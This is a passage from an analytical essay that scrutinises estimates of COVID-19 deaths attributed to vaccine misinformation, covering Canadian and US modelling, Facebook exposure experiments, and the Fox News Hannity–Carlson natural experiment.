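Attributing all vaccine refusal among people who believed COVID-19 was a hoax to that belief overstates its effect. Some people who never held the belief also refused the vaccine, so some believers would presumably have refused it anyway. The formula that Mansournia and Altman recommend accounts for this by multiplying the share of believers by 1 − 1/*RR*, where *RR* here compares how often believers and non-believers are hesitant. The Canadian model leaves out this factor, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

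The panel cites a 2021 poll in which 16% of Canadians thought the severity of the pandemic was exaggerated. If that is the share of believers in the whole population, about 47% of believers were hesitant, compared with 8% of everyone else. The *RR* is then about 6, and the estimate of extra vaccinations falls from 2.35 million to about 2 million. This is only approximate because the two polls asked different questions, but the correction looks modest. The estimate depends much more on why believers were more likely to be hesitant.

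Anderson attributed the refusers' position to a deep distrust of government, doctors and vaccines, and of where the world was heading. In the Abacus poll, 40% of refusers did not trust doctors, compared with 17% of reluctant people. Only 6% of refusers thought their doctor could change their mind, and only 3% thought a friend or relative could. Anderson expected most of them to hold out unless remaining unvaccinated became too costly or inconvenient. Such people may call the disease a hoax because they have already decided to refuse, and they might have found another justification if nobody had told them it was a hoax.

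Reluctant people were easier to persuade than refusers. A third told Abacus that their doctor could persuade them. Abacus Data's *Almost All Plan to Get a Second Shot* (2021) reports that their share of the adult population fell from 21% in May to 13% in June, and by August it was 7%. The share of refusers hardly changed, at 6% in June and 7% in August. The model's assumption is therefore more plausible for reluctant people than for refusers. But refusers make up about two thirds of the people whom No Hoax converts, since they were twice as likely to hold the belief. Even among reluctant people, 83% were wary of vaccines in general and almost half hated needles, and removing the hoax claim would have eliminated neither problem.

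Another Canadian poll asked people for their reasons as well as their beliefs. In the Angus Reid Institute's *Dwindling group of unvaccinated cite 'personal freedom' and 'health concerns'* (2021), 90% of unvaccinated people agreed that the risks of COVID-19 were overstated, but 34% gave the lack of a serious threat as a main reason for not getting vaccinated. Personal freedom and health concerns were each a main reason for 58%. A model that converted everyone with the belief to vaccination would convert 90% of this group, including many who did not consider the belief a main reason.

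The poll suggests that the hoax belief was often not decisive, though self-reported motives are imperfect evidence. It does not rule out a role for other misinformation. Three quarters of the unvaccinated thought the vaccine's side effects were worse than the virus, so many of the "health concerns" probably came from false claims about safety.

The COVID States Project's *COVID-19 vaccine misinformation trends*, a report on surveys of Americans, found that a third of the people who believed false claims about the vaccines knew that scientific and medical experts rejected those claims. Distrust of experts explains this more easily than simple ignorance does, and that distrust would have existed even without the false claims.

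Many other people hold a false belief and get vaccinated anyway. *Vaccine-related misinformation and attitude toward COVID-19 vaccination in Japan* analysed 28,175 survey responses collected when vaccines were widely available. Among people unwilling to get vaccinated, 36.6% agreed with at least one of seven false statements, compared with 8.1% of people already vaccinated. Because far more people were vaccinated than unwilling, the vaccinated people who agreed with a false statement outnumbered the unwilling people who did by almost three to one. Nearly two thirds of the unwilling agreed with none of the statements.

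The Canadian panel had two kinds of evidence for treating the link as causal. The first is surveys from France, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Spain, the United States and Mexico, in which people who believed conspiracy theories or were more susceptible to misinformation were less willing to get vaccinated. We would expect this whether the beliefs cause refusal or distrust causes both the beliefs and the refusal. The second is an experiment in the United Kingdom and the United States, in which five images of common vaccine misinformation lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by about 6%.

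An experiment can rule out confounding and reverse causation, so this is better evidence that misinformation has some effect, but it does not support an effect nearly as large as the model's. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes from several such experiments that the average impact on intentions is small. Months of exposure may do more than five images, and believing a claim may affect people more than merely seeing it. But this evidence does not suggest that most believers would have accepted the vaccine if they had never encountered the claim.

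The panel's wording is sometimes more cautious than its calculations. The panel says misinformation "contributed to" hesitancy in more than 2.3 million people, which could be true even if most of them would have refused anyway. Levine distinguishes cases in which an exposure played a part from cases that would not have occurred without it. The model's count of averted deaths depends on cases of the second kind, but the poll is at best evidence of the first.

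### What the model leaves out

The panel calls its results conservative, and in some respects they are. Most importantly, the model leaves out the effect of vaccination on transmission. In any given week, an unvaccinated agent has the same chance of infection in every scenario, however many other agents are vaccinated. In reality, 2.35 million more vaccinated people would have spread the virus less and so protected others. The model also uses official counts of cases and deaths, which were probably too low, and it stops before the Omicron variant spread. Leaving out costs such as doctors' fees, lost wages and long COVID treatment makes the cost estimate conservative but does not affect the estimate of deaths.

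These omissions lower the number of deaths that each extra vaccination averts, whereas the causal assumption raises the number of extra vaccinations, so the omissions do not compensate for the assumption. If including transmission doubled the deaths averted per vaccination, but only a tenth of believers would have accepted vaccination, the toll would be 560 rather than 2,800. To reach 2,800, each vaccination would have to avert ten times as many deaths as in the model. At that rate, vaccination would have averted 28,000 deaths if all the believers had accepted it, more than three times as many as occurred in the baseline. If half of the believers would have accepted, each vaccination would have to avert only twice as many deaths as in the model, which is at least arithmetically possible.

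The sensitivity analysis doesn't address the problem either. The modellers varied inputs such as infection rates, hospitalisation rates and costs by 10% in each direction, which changed the results by roughly 10%. They did not vary the share of believers who would have accepted the vaccine, so the 10% margin could make the estimate look much more certain than it is.

### Two estimates for the United States

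Largely the same team produced the American estimate of 45,000 deaths in 2021. Sachiko Ozawa, who led the Canadian modelling while serving on the panel, worked on both estimates with her colleagues Colleen Higgins and Hui-Han Chen. Higgins and colleagues again compared a baseline with scenarios in which they removed misinformation. They estimate a range of 40,800 to 50,000 deaths, as well as 2.3 million cases, 66,000 hospitalisations and $2 billion in hospital costs.

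*Cost of Vaccine Misinformation on the US Healthcare System* (Higgins, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract of the same work, describes the main inputs as the prevalence of vaccine misinformation and of vaccine hesitancy in each state and age group. This is an improvement on the Canadian model, in which willingness to get vaccinated varied by province, age and sex but the figures for false belief were national. But to estimate deaths from the prevalence of a false belief, a model also needs the share of hesitancy that would disappear along with the belief, which the study's abstracts do not give. The range of deaths, about 10% either side of the central estimate, is much like the Canadian model's and seems too narrow to include serious doubt about that share.

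Jia and colleagues estimated 232,000 deaths from non-vaccination over 15 months. That averages about 15,500 a month, or around 108,000 between June and December 2021, and the 45,000 would be roughly 40% of these. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because few of the 232,000 deaths came after April 2022 and the comparison leaves out the spring of 2021. In the Canadian model, the hoax belief alone accounts for 93% of the deaths from hesitancy. The American estimate is much less extreme, but whether 40% is right depends on the same unanswered question about what believers would otherwise have done.

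The American totals also seem inconsistent. The 45,000 deaths equal 68% of the 66,000 hospitalisations, compared with about 22% in the Canadian No Hoax scenario. Some people die of COVID-19 without reaching hospital, and countries differ in whom they admit, but these factors seem unlikely to explain a threefold difference. If the hospital count is right, the Canadian ratio would imply about 14,000 deaths. Alternatively, the death toll could be right, and the hospital count and the $2 billion figure too low.

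Tavares (2026), in *Protecting vaccine confidence*, uses the 45,000 deaths more broadly, to show the harm from declining confidence in vaccines. That may be closer to what such models measure, since they count people who refuse vaccines out of distrust as long as those people also hold a false belief.

An earlier estimate, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in 2021, put the cost of misinformation and disinformation about COVID-19 vaccines at $50 million to $300 million a day. According to Epidemiology Monitor's *Hopkins Center Makes Visible The Harms And Costs Of Bad Information*, the researchers estimated that voluntary non-vaccination was doing at least $1 billion of harm a day, then assumed that between 5% and 30% of this was due to false information. Carome's *Outrage of the Month* (2022) lists the components of this harm as hospital costs, long-term health costs and a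 monetary value for the lives lost.

The center's other figures use the same percentages. It estimated that 2 million to 12 million people were unvaccinated because of false information, which is 5% to 30% of 40 million. The television station WBBJ reported in *Docs debunk vaccine myths, discuss misinformation challenges* that the center estimated 15 to 90 deaths a day in the summer of 2021, which is 5% to 30% of 300.

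This calculation is much cruder than a simulation with a million agents, but it is easier to judge because the answer clearly depends on the assumed share. The sixfold range reflects how little the researchers knew about that share. If we apply the same 5% to 30% to the 3,000 deaths in the Canadian scenario of full acceptance, misinformation would account for 150 to 900 of them. The newer American model implies a share of roughly 40%, which is above the top of the Johns Hopkins range.

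### Who counts as a believer

All these models also depend on how a survey defines belief. The Abacus statement that COVID-19 is "a hoax or greatly exaggerated" combines a conspiracy theory with a judgement many people might make about their own risk. A healthy 20-year-old who thought the news overstated the danger could agree without doubting that the disease was real. Anderson himself wrote that reluctant people "don't think COVID-19 is a hoax", although a third of them had agreed with the combined statement.

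Estimates of how many people believe a false claim depend on how firmly they must believe it to be counted. KFF (2026) asked 2,480 American adults in May 2026 about four false claims, including that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism and that COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus. For each claim, at least half of the respondents chose "probably true" or "probably false". Only 3% to 8% called any one claim definitely true, and 1.3% called all four definitely true, as Drew Altman (2026) of KFF reports in *Americans May Be Smarter About Vaccines Than You Think*.

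For the claim about deaths from COVID-19 vaccines, 19% answered "probably true" and at most 8% "definitely true". A modeller who counted both groups as believers would therefore have more than three times as many as one who counted only the second. Neither method is obviously better. Counting only firm believers leaves out people whom a false claim has made just uncertain enough to delay vaccination, while counting both groups includes many people whose answers might change within a week and may not affect their decisions.

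The same poll can be used to test the Canadian method on childhood vaccination. Among parents who had skipped or delayed recommended vaccines for their children, 57% thought it definitely or probably true that the MMR vaccine causes autism, compared with 30% of parents who had kept their children up to date and 36% of parents overall. These figures imply that about a fifth of parents had skipped or delayed a vaccine, and that around two thirds of those who thought the autism claim definitely or probably true had kept their children up to date.

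The Canadian method would attribute 57% of the skipping and delaying to the belief. But about 35% of the parents who leaned towards the claim had skipped or delayed a vaccine, compared with 15% of the others, a relative risk of about 2.4. The formula from Mansournia and Altman gives a lower share of 57% × (1 − 1/2.4), or about 33%.

Even 33% is right only if the belief explains the whole difference between the two groups of parents. KFF found that the link between belief and skipped vaccines persisted after it adjusted for factors such as age, education and partisanship, so those factors are unlikely to explain all of it. KFF did not list trust among the factors, but in the same poll, 46% of adults without a health care provider they trusted leaned towards the claim about COVID-19 vaccine deaths, compared with about a quarter of those who had one. Parents who distrust doctors may be more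 likely both to believe such claims and to skip vaccines. A single survey cannot show how many of them would have vaccinated their children if they had never heard the claims.

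## Multiplying reach by persuasive effect

A survey records what people believe after they have met a claim or gone looking for it. In an experiment, the researcher decides who meets it. If chance determines which participants see a false headline, those who see it and those who don't should be alike in distrust, politics and fear of needles. A later difference in their willingness to get vaccinated is then due to the headline, which gives a persuasive effect for each viewing. If a platform also discloses how often people saw the headline, researchers can multiply the two numbers, do the same for every other item, and add up the results:

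Fall in intention per user = sum over all items of (views × effect per view) / number of users

Suppose a platform's users see a false headline 2 million times, and each viewing lowers the intention to get vaccinated by 1 percentage point on average, for a total of 20,000 lost intentions. They see a milder, accurate story 20 million times, and each viewing lowers intention by 0.2 points on average, for a total of 40,000. The milder story does twice the damage because it has one-fifth the effect per view but ten times the views.

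This method uses a control group, which shows what people say when they have not seen the claim. It therefore does not have to assume, as the Canadian model did, that everyone who believes a claim would otherwise have accepted a vaccine. It does assume that a headline has the same effect in a feed as in a survey, that the effects of many headlines add up, and that people who lose the intention to get vaccinated then miss doses.

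### The effect of seeing a claim once

The best-known measurement comes from an experiment run in September 2020, when COVID-19 vaccines were still in development, and reported in *Measuring the Impact of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Vaccination Intent* (Loomba, de Figueiredo and Piatek, 2021). Of the 8,001 participants in the United Kingdom and the United States, some saw five social media posts containing misinformation and others saw factual information. Beforehand, 54.1% of the British participants and 42.5% of the Americans said they would "definitely" accept a vaccine. Relative to factual information, the misinformation lowered that share by 6.2 percentage points in the United Kingdom (95% interval 3.9 to 8.5) and 6.4 points in the United States (4.0 to 8.8). Posts that sounded scientific were associated with larger falls. The fall of about 6% cited by the Canadian panel comes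 from this experiment.

The figure may be too high. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) points out that participants had to answer five questions after every post, including whether it made them less inclined to get vaccinated and whether they trusted it. Few people ask themselves such questions while scrolling through a feed, and answering them repeatedly may have contributed to the effect. The measured fall also includes anyone who moved from "definitely" to a less certain answer, though they may still get vaccinated.

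Heidi Larson, one of the researchers, acknowledged in Imperial College London's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine* that the study could not replicate a real social media platform. The study also has no data on reach. Applying a fall of 6.4 percentage points to all roughly 260 million American adults would mean more than 16 million fewer people intending to get vaccinated, but only if every adult had seen five misinformation posts and paid them as much attention as the study's participants did.

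Later trials have often found smaller effects. De Saint Laurent and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments in June and July 2021, when vaccines were available in many countries. In the first, 1,269 unvaccinated people each read three headlines. One group's headlines included one fabricated story against the vaccines, such as a report that a Pfizer whistleblower had died in a suspicious crash. This group's average intention to get vaccinated was 4.99 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.96 in the control group. In the second experiment, accurate headlines unfavourable to the vaccines made no significant difference either.

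The third experiment, with 1,548 people, tested the effect of repetition. Participants who saw a false anti-vaccine headline twice, about three days apart, rated it as more accurate than participants who saw it once (2.56 against 2.18 on a five-point scale). Their intention to get vaccinated did not fall. People who had seen anti-vaccine headlines were slightly more willing to get vaccinated than the control group, although a Bayesian analysis suggested this difference was unreliable. Belief in the headlines and willingness to get vaccinated were almost uncorrelated.

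These results are less at odds with the earlier experiment than they look. If the effects of the five posts simply add up, each post lowered intention by about 1.3 percentage points, or roughly 0.08 points on a seven-point scale. The first of the later experiments could not have detected an effect that small. It had about 420 people per group, and their answers varied so widely that the margin of error on the difference was about 0.3 points. The third experiment is stronger evidence against a fall in intention, because its results leaned towards an increase.

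*The Resilience of Attitude Toward Vaccination* (Béchard, Gramaccia and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with a similar problem. The 525 participants, all English-speaking Canadians, each read one of four versions of an article on the side effects of mRNA vaccines, two in a journalistic style and two in an ideologically biased one. Confidence in COVID-19 vaccines, on a scale from 8 to 40, averaged about 31 after the journalistic versions and about 30 after the biased ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and general attitude to vaccination mattered far more. But one point is 3% of that scale, so the result is compatible with no effect and also with an effect larger than that of a single post in 2020. All the participants read about side effects, so the trial compares two ways of presenting them and cannot show how either compares with reading nothing.

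Timing may explain some of the variation. De Saint Laurent and colleagues suggest that misinformation has more influence while people are forming an opinion than afterwards. In September 2020 people had not yet had to decide whether to get a COVID-19 vaccine, but most Canadians had done so at least once by November 2022, when Béchard and colleagues ran their trial. The content of the claim also matters. In an earlier experiment with 3,746 people, which de Saint Laurent and colleagues describe, a false story that a contact-tracing app was monitoring people's activities cut intentions to download it by 5%, while a vaccine conspiracy story had no significant effect on vaccination intentions.

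### From 130 headlines to 13,206 links

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published the most ambitious use of the method in *Science* in 2024. Their study combines experiments on 18,725 people with data on 13,206 links and about 233 million US Facebook users (Allen, 2025, *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*).

VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes the two experiments. In the first, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 items that fact-checkers had debunked, and reported their willingness to get vaccinated before and after. A single false item lowered intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average, close to the 1.3 points per post implied by the 2020 experiment. Some items had much larger effects than others, and falsity alone did not make an item persuasive.

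To find out what lowered people's intentions to get vaccinated, the researchers ran a second experiment, in which 10,122 people saw headlines from 90 widely shared articles about the vaccines. A separate group rated the headlines for qualities such as surprise, plausibility and political slant, and the researchers used a regression across the headlines to test which qualities predicted a fall in intentions. The only consistent predictor was how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. False headlines lowered intentions more than true ones, but falsity made no significant further difference once the regression accounted for the suggestion of harm. It also didn't matter whether the headline came from a mainstream or a low-quality site.

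This allowed the researchers to predict effects for headlines they had never tested. They combined ratings from ordinary people with language-processing software, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). The predictions covered all 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines that Facebook users had publicly shared more than 100 times in the first three months of 2021. Facebook had released data on how many users saw each link.

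Users saw the links 2.7 billion times. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false, out of context or partly false received 8.7 million of those views, or 0.3%. According to *Study*, a news report from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota, the researchers multiplied views by predicted effects and estimated that flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user. They estimated that unflagged links casting doubt on the vaccines lowered intentions by 2.28 points, 46 times as much.

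Flagged links received 8.7 million views among 233 million users, or about 0.037 views per user. At 1.5 points per view, that would lower intentions by 0.056 points. The published figure of 0.05 implies about 1.3 points per view. Unflagged links were less persuasive per view, so to lower intentions by 2.28 points, they must have received at least 1.7 views per user, or about 400 million in total.

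The larger figure depends more heavily on prediction. The researchers tested only 130 headlines, 40 of them already debunked, and had to predict the effects of thousands of others. Random errors in those predictions will largely cancel out, but a model that consistently overestimates the effects of mild headlines would inflate the total. A few very popular links also account for much of the total. Facebook users saw one *Chicago Tribune* story 54.9 million times, more than six times as often as all flagged links combined. If each view lowered intentions by 1 point, that headline alone would account for 0.24 points, about a tenth of the total.

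### When an accurate story counts as misinformation

The *Tribune* headline reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination and that the CDC was looking into the cause. It was accurate, and the article made clear that nobody yet knew the cause of death. But the headline suggested that the vaccine was to blame, and most people who see a link never open it. It is fair to call such content misleading, as MIT Sloan does, or factual, as Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* does in announcing the same study.

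A headline that leads most readers to a false conclusion arguably qualifies as misinformation. But the 2.28 points come from all the unflagged content that cast doubt on the vaccines, which could include a careful report of a real but rare side effect. Such a report may lower a reader's intention to get vaccinated by telling them something true. Counting that as harm from misinformation would be a mistake if the reader weighed the information well, and questionable even if they weighed it badly.

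Fact-checkers examine only a fraction of what circulates, so some unflagged links must have been false. The 46-fold gap therefore also shouldn't be read as a comparison of true and false content. Sites with a reputation for low credibility received 5.1% of the views, or about 138 million, about 16 times as many as flagged links. Even so, VaccineNation reports that the overall effect came almost entirely from unflagged stories on mainstream sites.

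Removing every flagged link would therefore have recovered about 0.05 points, and recovering the rest would have required suppressing news from established newspapers. The flagged links had few views partly because Facebook was already showing them to fewer people, so their 0.3% share may be a poor guide to how far the same claims would have spread without moderation.

### From lost intentions to missed vaccinations

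Allen, Watts and Rand also made an exploratory estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the sceptical content. The overall 2.3-percentage-point fall in vaccination intentions amounts to about 5.4 million of the 233 million users. An estimate of 3 million is therefore equivalent to assuming that about 56% of the lost intentions became missed vaccinations.

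A headline that changes people's stated intentions may change their behaviour much less. Stated intentions predict behaviour fairly well, and De Saint Laurent and colleagues cite research on alcohol consumption and attendance at health screening. But that research compares people with strong and weak intentions, who also differ in habits, circumstances and experience, which a headline doesn't change. An average also doesn't show how individuals changed. A fall of 1.5 percentage points could mean that 15 people in 1,000 gave up on the vaccine, or that all 1,000 became slightly less keen and perhaps none of them missed a dose.

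The researchers measured intentions immediately after exposure, but many Americans who saw a headline in January 2021 could not book a dose until spring. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues note in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) that effects on attitudes and beliefs tend to decay quickly. If an effect of 1.5 points halved every two weeks, less than 0.1 points would remain after eight weeks. No one has measured the rate of decay for these headlines, but a calculation that uses the immediate effect assumes there is none.

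Repeated exposure could make the result too low or too high. De Saint Laurent and colleagues found in their third experiment that familiar claims seem truer, so months of alarming stories might have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. But the tenth story about a suspicious death may add little to the first nine, and someone who has already decided against a vaccine can't be dissuaded again.

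This matters most if a few people see most of the content. Budak and colleagues cite research in which less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019. If the 400 million views on Facebook had been equally concentrated, 1% of users would have seen almost 150 sceptical links each, and everyone else would have seen only one link for every four people. At 1 percentage point per link, the intentions of that 1% would have fallen by almost 150 points, which is impossible. The views in 2021 cannot have been that concentrated, since the *Tribune* story alone reached more than a fifth of US Facebook users. But the simple sum overstates the effect more when views are more concentrated.

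The heaviest readers may also have made up their minds already. In the first two experiments by de Saint Laurent and colleagues, people who had already said they opposed the vaccines averaged about 2 or less on the seven-point scale whatever they read, so their intentions had little room to fall. Allen, Watts and Rand found that the effect of false items did not vary significantly with people's prior intentions. This is somewhat reassuring, but detecting a difference between groups requires a much larger sample than detecting an average effect.

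Budak and colleagues point out that competing messages can weaken persuasion. A survey participant sees one headline and answers at once, but a Facebook user might see a story about a doctor's death in the morning and a friend's vaccination photo in the afternoon. If people in early 2021 were also hearing from doctors, employers and relatives, an effect measured in isolation is probably too large.

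Some omissions lower the estimate instead. The data cover only Facebook links with more than a few public shares, so they exclude videos, photos and text that users posted directly, as well as everything on other platforms. VaccineNation therefore calls the result a lower bound, which it would be if the estimated effect of each view were right. That estimate may be too high, so the total could be too high or too low, even for Facebook alone.

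### What 3 million missed vaccinations would mean in deaths

The study does not estimate deaths, but its result can be roughly converted into deaths to compare it with the others. Research on antivaccine tweets gives a rate of 57 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 unvaccinated people over six months. At that rate, 1,710 of 3 million unvaccinated people would die. If vaccination prevents 94% of those deaths, the missed vaccinations caused about 1,600 deaths.

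A death rate from the model by Zhong and colleagues gives a very different answer. In that model, vaccinating 100% of adults instead of 90% prevents a further 94,000 deaths among about 26 million people by the end of April 2022, or 360 per 100,000. The rate is this high partly because the model covers more than six months and includes the Delta and Omicron waves. At this rate, 3 million missed vaccinations would lead to about 11,000 deaths. The table applies both rates to all the sceptical content and to the flagged links alone, dividing the 3 million people in proportion to the fall in intentions.

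| Content counted as misinformation | People left unvaccinated | Deaths at the lower rate | Deaths at the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged links only | 64,000 | 35 | 230 |
| All vaccine-sceptical links | 3,000,000 | 1,600 | 11,000 |

All four death tolls are illustrations. They assume that the 3 million figure is correct and that these people stayed unvaccinated throughout the period. If a headline in February only delayed someone's vaccination until June, that person was unprotected for a few months but vaccinated through the autumn and winter. The people who changed their minds may also have been younger or older than the average unvaccinated adult, and the risk of death from COVID-19 rises steeply with age.

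Even the largest of the four estimates is well below the 45,000 deaths that Higgins and colleagues attribute to misinformation about the vaccines in 2021. This is partly because it covers only three months of links on a single platform, while theirs covers misinformation from every source. The rest of the difference could come from the assumption in a survey-based model about how much hesitancy would disappear if people no longer held a false belief.

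### The dispute over how much misinformation matters

Budak, Watts and colleagues argue that public debate greatly exaggerates how much false and inflammatory content people see. Large view counts are misleading when reported without the total. The 20 most-viewed Facebook posts in the United States in the first quarter of 2023 had 776 million views combined, but this was only 0.04% of all views on the platform. Fake news sites made up 0.1% of Americans' media diet in research that counted television as well as online content.

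Counts of likes and shares are also misleading, because people share different things from what they read. In one American study, 7.0% of clicks on links with at least 100 public shares went to fake news sites, compared with 2.5% of clicks in representative data. Allen, Watts and Rand used a similar threshold to choose their links, so their sample probably contained more false news than the average feed. Even so, flagged links got only 0.3% of the views.

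Budak and colleagues conclude that exposure to false content is rare for most people and concentrated in a fringe with strong motives to look for it. They want researchers and platforms to focus on the heaviest consumers, where they think the risk of real harm is greatest. They also expect more false content outside the United States and Western Europe. In 2020, Facebook spent only 13% of its moderation hours on content from outside the United States. The Facebook estimate is therefore a poor guide to countries where platforms remove less and reliable newspapers are scarcer.

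Misinformation can cause many deaths even when it is a small share of what people see. The formula at the start of this section uses the number of views, and 8.7 million views have the same direct effect whether they are 0.3% or 30% of the total. The share matters only indirectly, if the other content dilutes or contradicts the false claims.

Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *Why misinformation must not be ignored*, reject the claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it has no causal influence. They argue that its prevalence is not negligible under "reasonably inclusive definitions". The Facebook data support both sides, since flagged links had few views but misleading coverage in the broader sense had hundreds of millions. Much of this part of the dispute is about whether a headline like the *Tribune*'s counts as misinformation.

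*Why misinformation must not be ignored* reviews the literature and concludes that misinformation affects important beliefs and behaviours. Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, reply that misinformation shapes the form of mistaken beliefs, such as the idea that vaccines cause autism, but that this does not show that misinformation causes people to refuse vaccines. In their view, people are willing to consume and act on misinformation because of deeper problems such as polarisation and widespread mistrust.

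The experiments count against the strongest version of this reply. Participants who saw a false headline were no more mistrustful beforehand than those who saw a neutral one, and in the largest studies their intentions still fell. But the fall was small, and the researchers measured it only at the next question in the survey. Altay and Mercier could accept this result and still be right about refusal. The control group missed only one headline on one day, and its members could still find the same claim, or a substitute for it, later.

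Better measurements of reach would help with the first part of the dispute, but another study like the one in *Science* may not appear soon. *Misinformed about misinformation*, a commentary on the debate, describes platforms withdrawing the data that researchers need, particularly in the Global South. Resolving the second part requires data on people whose exposure changed for weeks or months for reasons unrelated to their own mistrust, and on what they did afterward.

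## Natural experiments in news and broadcasting

In a natural experiment, something unrelated to people's health or beliefs determines who sees or hears a claim. For example, if a hill blocks a television signal, researchers can compare deaths in areas that did and didn't receive the broadcast, without knowing what anyone believed or decided.

Suppose a television channel broadcasts a false health claim. In towns with good reception, 30% of people watch the channel, while behind the hill only 10% do. Over the next year the disease kills 52 people per 100,000 in the towns with good reception and 50 per 100,000 behind the hill. If the towns are otherwise alike, the 2 extra deaths are due to the extra 20% of people who watch, which is 10 deaths per 100,000 viewers. In general:

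Effect of exposure = difference in outcome / difference in exposure

This works only if the accident changes exposure and affects the outcome in no other way. Researchers can check the first condition by measuring who watches, but they can never fully check the second. If ambulances take longer to get behind the hill and this causes 1 extra death per 100,000 people there, the channel's true effect is 15 deaths per 100,000 viewers, not 10. Such errors are larger when the accident changes exposure less. If the hill changed viewing by 2 percentage points instead of 20, the same ambulance deaths would shift the estimate by 50 per 100,000 viewers instead of 5.

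### Death rates by party

Many well-known comparisons do not rely on such an accident. Silver's *Fine, I'll run a regression analysis* lists COVID-19 deaths per million people since February 2021 in four states with similar shares of elderly residents: 3,454 in West Virginia, 2,992 in Florida, 1,881 in Maine and 1,210 in Vermont. The order matches the states' politics and vaccine uptake.

State totals cannot show whether the people who died were Republicans. In *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters in Florida and Ohio*, Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023) matched individual death records to voter registrations and measured excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years. Until the end of April 2021, the two parties' excess death rates were about the same. Once all adults could get a vaccine, the rate was 7.7 percentage points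 (43%) higher among Republicans than among Democrats, which implies that deaths were roughly 26% above the expected number for Republicans and 18% for Democrats.

The timing makes vaccination a likely explanation for much of the gap between the parties, although the researchers did not know who had been vaccinated. Even if vaccine refusal explains the whole gap, party registration does not measure exposure to misinformation. Distrust of government, for example, could have produced part of the gap without any false claims. False claims also reached Democrats, and any deaths they caused equally in both parties do not show up in the gap. The number of deaths due to misinformation could therefore be higher or lower than the gap. Comparisons of counties with more and fewer antivaccine tweets have the same weakness.

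### Two hosts on the same channel

In early 2020 the two most popular cable news programmes in the United States covered the new coronavirus very differently. Both were on Fox News, one straight after the other, and each had about 4 million viewers a day. Tucker Carlson warned from late January that the virus was a serious threat. Sean Hannity barely mentioned it for most of February, then played down the danger and accused Democrats of using it as a political weapon. By mid-March Hannity's coverage had become as serious as Carlson's.

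*Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022) used this divergence to estimate the effect of television on COVID-19 deaths. An earlier version circulated in 2020 as *Misinformation During a Pandemic*. In transcripts from 2019, the two programmes were more alike than almost any other pair of prime-time shows on Fox News and MSNBC. Comparing their audiences therefore removes many of the differences between Fox viewers and other Americans.

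The researchers first surveyed 1,045 Fox viewers aged 55 or over. Hannity's viewers said they had begun taking precautions, such as washing their hands more often or avoiding large events, four to five days later than viewers of other Fox shows, and Carlson's viewers said three to four days earlier. But the survey relied on memory, and people who did not want to worry about the virus may already have preferred Hannity.

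County death counts don't depend on people's memories. After adjustment for many local characteristics, a county where Hannity's audience was larger relative to Carlson's by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between places) had 4% more deaths by 28 March and 9% more by 11 April. However, places that prefer Hannity could still differ from places that prefer Carlson in ways that nobody measured.

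To get around this, Bursztyn and colleagues looked for people who watched Hannity because of when they turned on the television. Carlson's show began at 8 p.m. Eastern Time and Hannity's at 9 p.m. Someone who starts watching at nine where Fox News is popular is quite likely to end up watching Hannity. For each media market, the researchers multiplied the share of households watching something other than Fox during Hannity's hour by Fox's share of the audience outside the hours of the two shows. Neither share includes Hannity's audience, so his local popularity does not directly affect the measure. The table gives the product for four hypothetical markets.

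| Households watching other channels at nine | Fox share 10% | Fox share 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| Difference | 1.0 point | 0.2 points |

Late viewing may itself affect infections, since people watching television at home are not in bars. Fox may also be more popular in places where people are in poorer health or live farther from hospitals. The researchers adjusted for late viewing and Fox's popularity separately, so their estimate depends on how the two combine. If Hannity's coverage caused deaths, late viewing should be associated with a larger increase in deaths where Fox is popular than where it is not.

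With this method, a one-standard-deviation increase in Hannity's audience relative to Carlson's raised deaths by 26% on 28 March, 38% on 4 April and 33% on 11 April, though the last figure was marginally significant.

In a fast-growing epidemic, a small delay can produce a gap this large. If deaths double every three days, a county whose outbreak started one day earlier has 26% more deaths on any given date. This makes the result less surprising, but it is still hard to convert into a death toll, because a county that is a day ahead in March may have no more deaths than its neighbour by December. The effect on cases was already shrinking in late March, and the study ends in mid-April. The researchers also analysed the logarithm of one plus the number of deaths, so in a county with no deaths yet, a 26% increase means about a quarter of a death.

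### How far to trust the result

To test the result, Bursztyn and colleagues ran 768 versions of the analysis with different combinations of adjustments. Every version that compared counties within the same state showed a statistically significant effect on deaths on 28 March. Their measure of accidental viewing was not significantly related to any of the local characteristics they tested, but the margins of error were too wide to rule out strong links with income or with the Black and Hispanic shares of the population. When they left out five states with large early outbreaks, including New York and Washington, the estimates were smaller and only marginally significant.

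The researchers also cite timing as evidence. The two hosts' coverage differed most in mid-February. The difference in viewers' precautions peaked about two weeks later, followed by the effect on cases and, two weeks after that, the effect on deaths. This sequence fits the proposed explanation well. But any county whose outbreak began slightly early would have a lead that grew and then shrank as other counties caught up, so the pattern does not rule out other reasons for an early start.

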